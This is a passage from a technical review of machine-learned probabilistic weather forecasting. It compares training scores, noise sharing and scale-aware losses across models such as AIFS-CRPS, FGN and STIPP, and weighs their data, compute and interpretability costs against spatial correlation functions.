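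Shared noise cannot be the whole explanation either. In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) also trained the European Centre's model on a form of the CRPS, but they gave it separate random numbers at every point of its internal grid (40,320 points in the higher-resolution version). Its forecast maps still kept realistic detail for ten days, with no visible blurring. The network's layers pass information between neighbouring grid points, which probably helps. The ensemble members also start from the perturbed states of the Centre's physics-based ensemble, which are already coherent.

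Sharing noise can also create too much dependence. FGN's maps sometimes contain faint honeycomb patterns that follow its internal mesh, and Alet and colleagues suspect that 32 noise values may be slightly too few. Landry and colleagues suggest the same possible cause for STIPP's overly smooth time series. They also note that the global models forecast each step from the previous state, while STIPP produces all 42 hours at once and so relies more on the score to determine their order.

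Lakatos's graph network is another counterexample. Its variogram score for visibility was 27% worse after training on the CRPS than after training on the energy score. The separately calibrated quantiles, left unshuffled, were 26% worse. All stations share the network's output weights, so each output may have come to represent roughly the same quantile at every station, which would make the forecasts at different stations almost completely dependent.

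### Scores for separate spatial scales

Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026), in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, kept the European design and changed the training score. They first compared three scores: the CRPS, an energy score for the whole globe, and an energy score for each point's neighbourhood with a small global term added. Outside the tropics, all three gave nearly the same forecast skill. In the tropics, training with the neighbourhood score gave the best forecasts, and training with the global energy score gave somewhat worse forecasts than the other two.

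They then trained smaller models with twelve different losses and compared the forecasts' spectra, which show how much a field varies at each spatial scale. Training with plain CRPS or the global energy score controlled small-scale variation poorly. The energy score's theoretical advantage thus made no visible difference, which fits its low sensitivity to correlation.

Scale-aware losses did much better. One of them splits each field into a smooth part and several layers of finer detail, then applies the CRPS to each part. For two neighbouring points, the smooth part corresponds to their average and the detail to their difference. How uncertain each one is depends on the correlation between the points. Each CRPS still evaluates a single number, but a model with the wrong correlation would now score worse.

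The weights given to the different scales mattered at least as much as the choice of score. Smooth quantities such as pressure vary little at small scales, so those scales contribute little to the total loss unless the researchers increase their weight.

These results show that one-site training leaves part of the spatial structure poorly determined, even when the forecasts score well. They do not directly test the shared-noise explanation, because none of the models used one noise vector for the whole globe. The models were also small, with a grid spacing of about one degree, and Lang and colleagues caution that larger models or longer training could reduce the differences. A realistic spectrum also does not prove that the joint distribution is right, since one of the most successful losses for small scales added a score for the strength of each wave but not for its position.

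### What does the flexibility cost?

Most of the networks used much more training data than spatial NGR, which estimates its two correlation parameters from 25 days of station errors. The German generative network used eight years of data, STIPP about five, and the flow-matching network 17 years of reforecasts (forecasts for past dates made with a more recent model). The graph network needed only 30 days for irradiance, but it pooled data from all lead times. For visibility, 350 days were too few, so Lakatos used 530.

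Computing time is a smaller obstacle for station networks. For 20 stations, training ten of the German networks and generating 50 fields takes about two minutes on one graphics processor. Flow matching has to run its network 16 times per field, though halving the number of steps worsened the energy score by only 0.1%. The global models need far more computing, but they replace the weather model, which a correlation function only supplements. Training the higher-resolution European model took about a week on 128 graphics processors, and FGN's four networks required 490 processor-days each.

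A forecaster can interpret a fitted correlation function directly, because parameters such as a range of 100 km or a nugget of 10% have a physical meaning. A plot of the variogram also shows where the curve fits badly. To find the correlation between two stations under a generative network, the forecaster has to simulate many fields and calculate it from them, and the result may change from one forecast to the next. *Generative machine learning methods for multivariate ensemble post-processing* adds that even standard measures of predictor importance are hard to apply to such networks.

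A correlation function also covers places without a station, while the German network produces values only for the stations in its training group. In Lakatos's preliminary tests at stations without observations, the graph network gave improvements of up to 20% at some stations, but it needs further work for stations with a very different climate.

None of the station studies compared its neural network with spatial NGR. The closest comparison was with the Gaussian copula in the German tests, which estimated a separate correlation for every pair of stations. Several years of data are enough to estimate the 190 correlations among 20 stations. The tests therefore do not show how a neural network would compare with a two-parameter correlation function when the training record is short or there are many stations.
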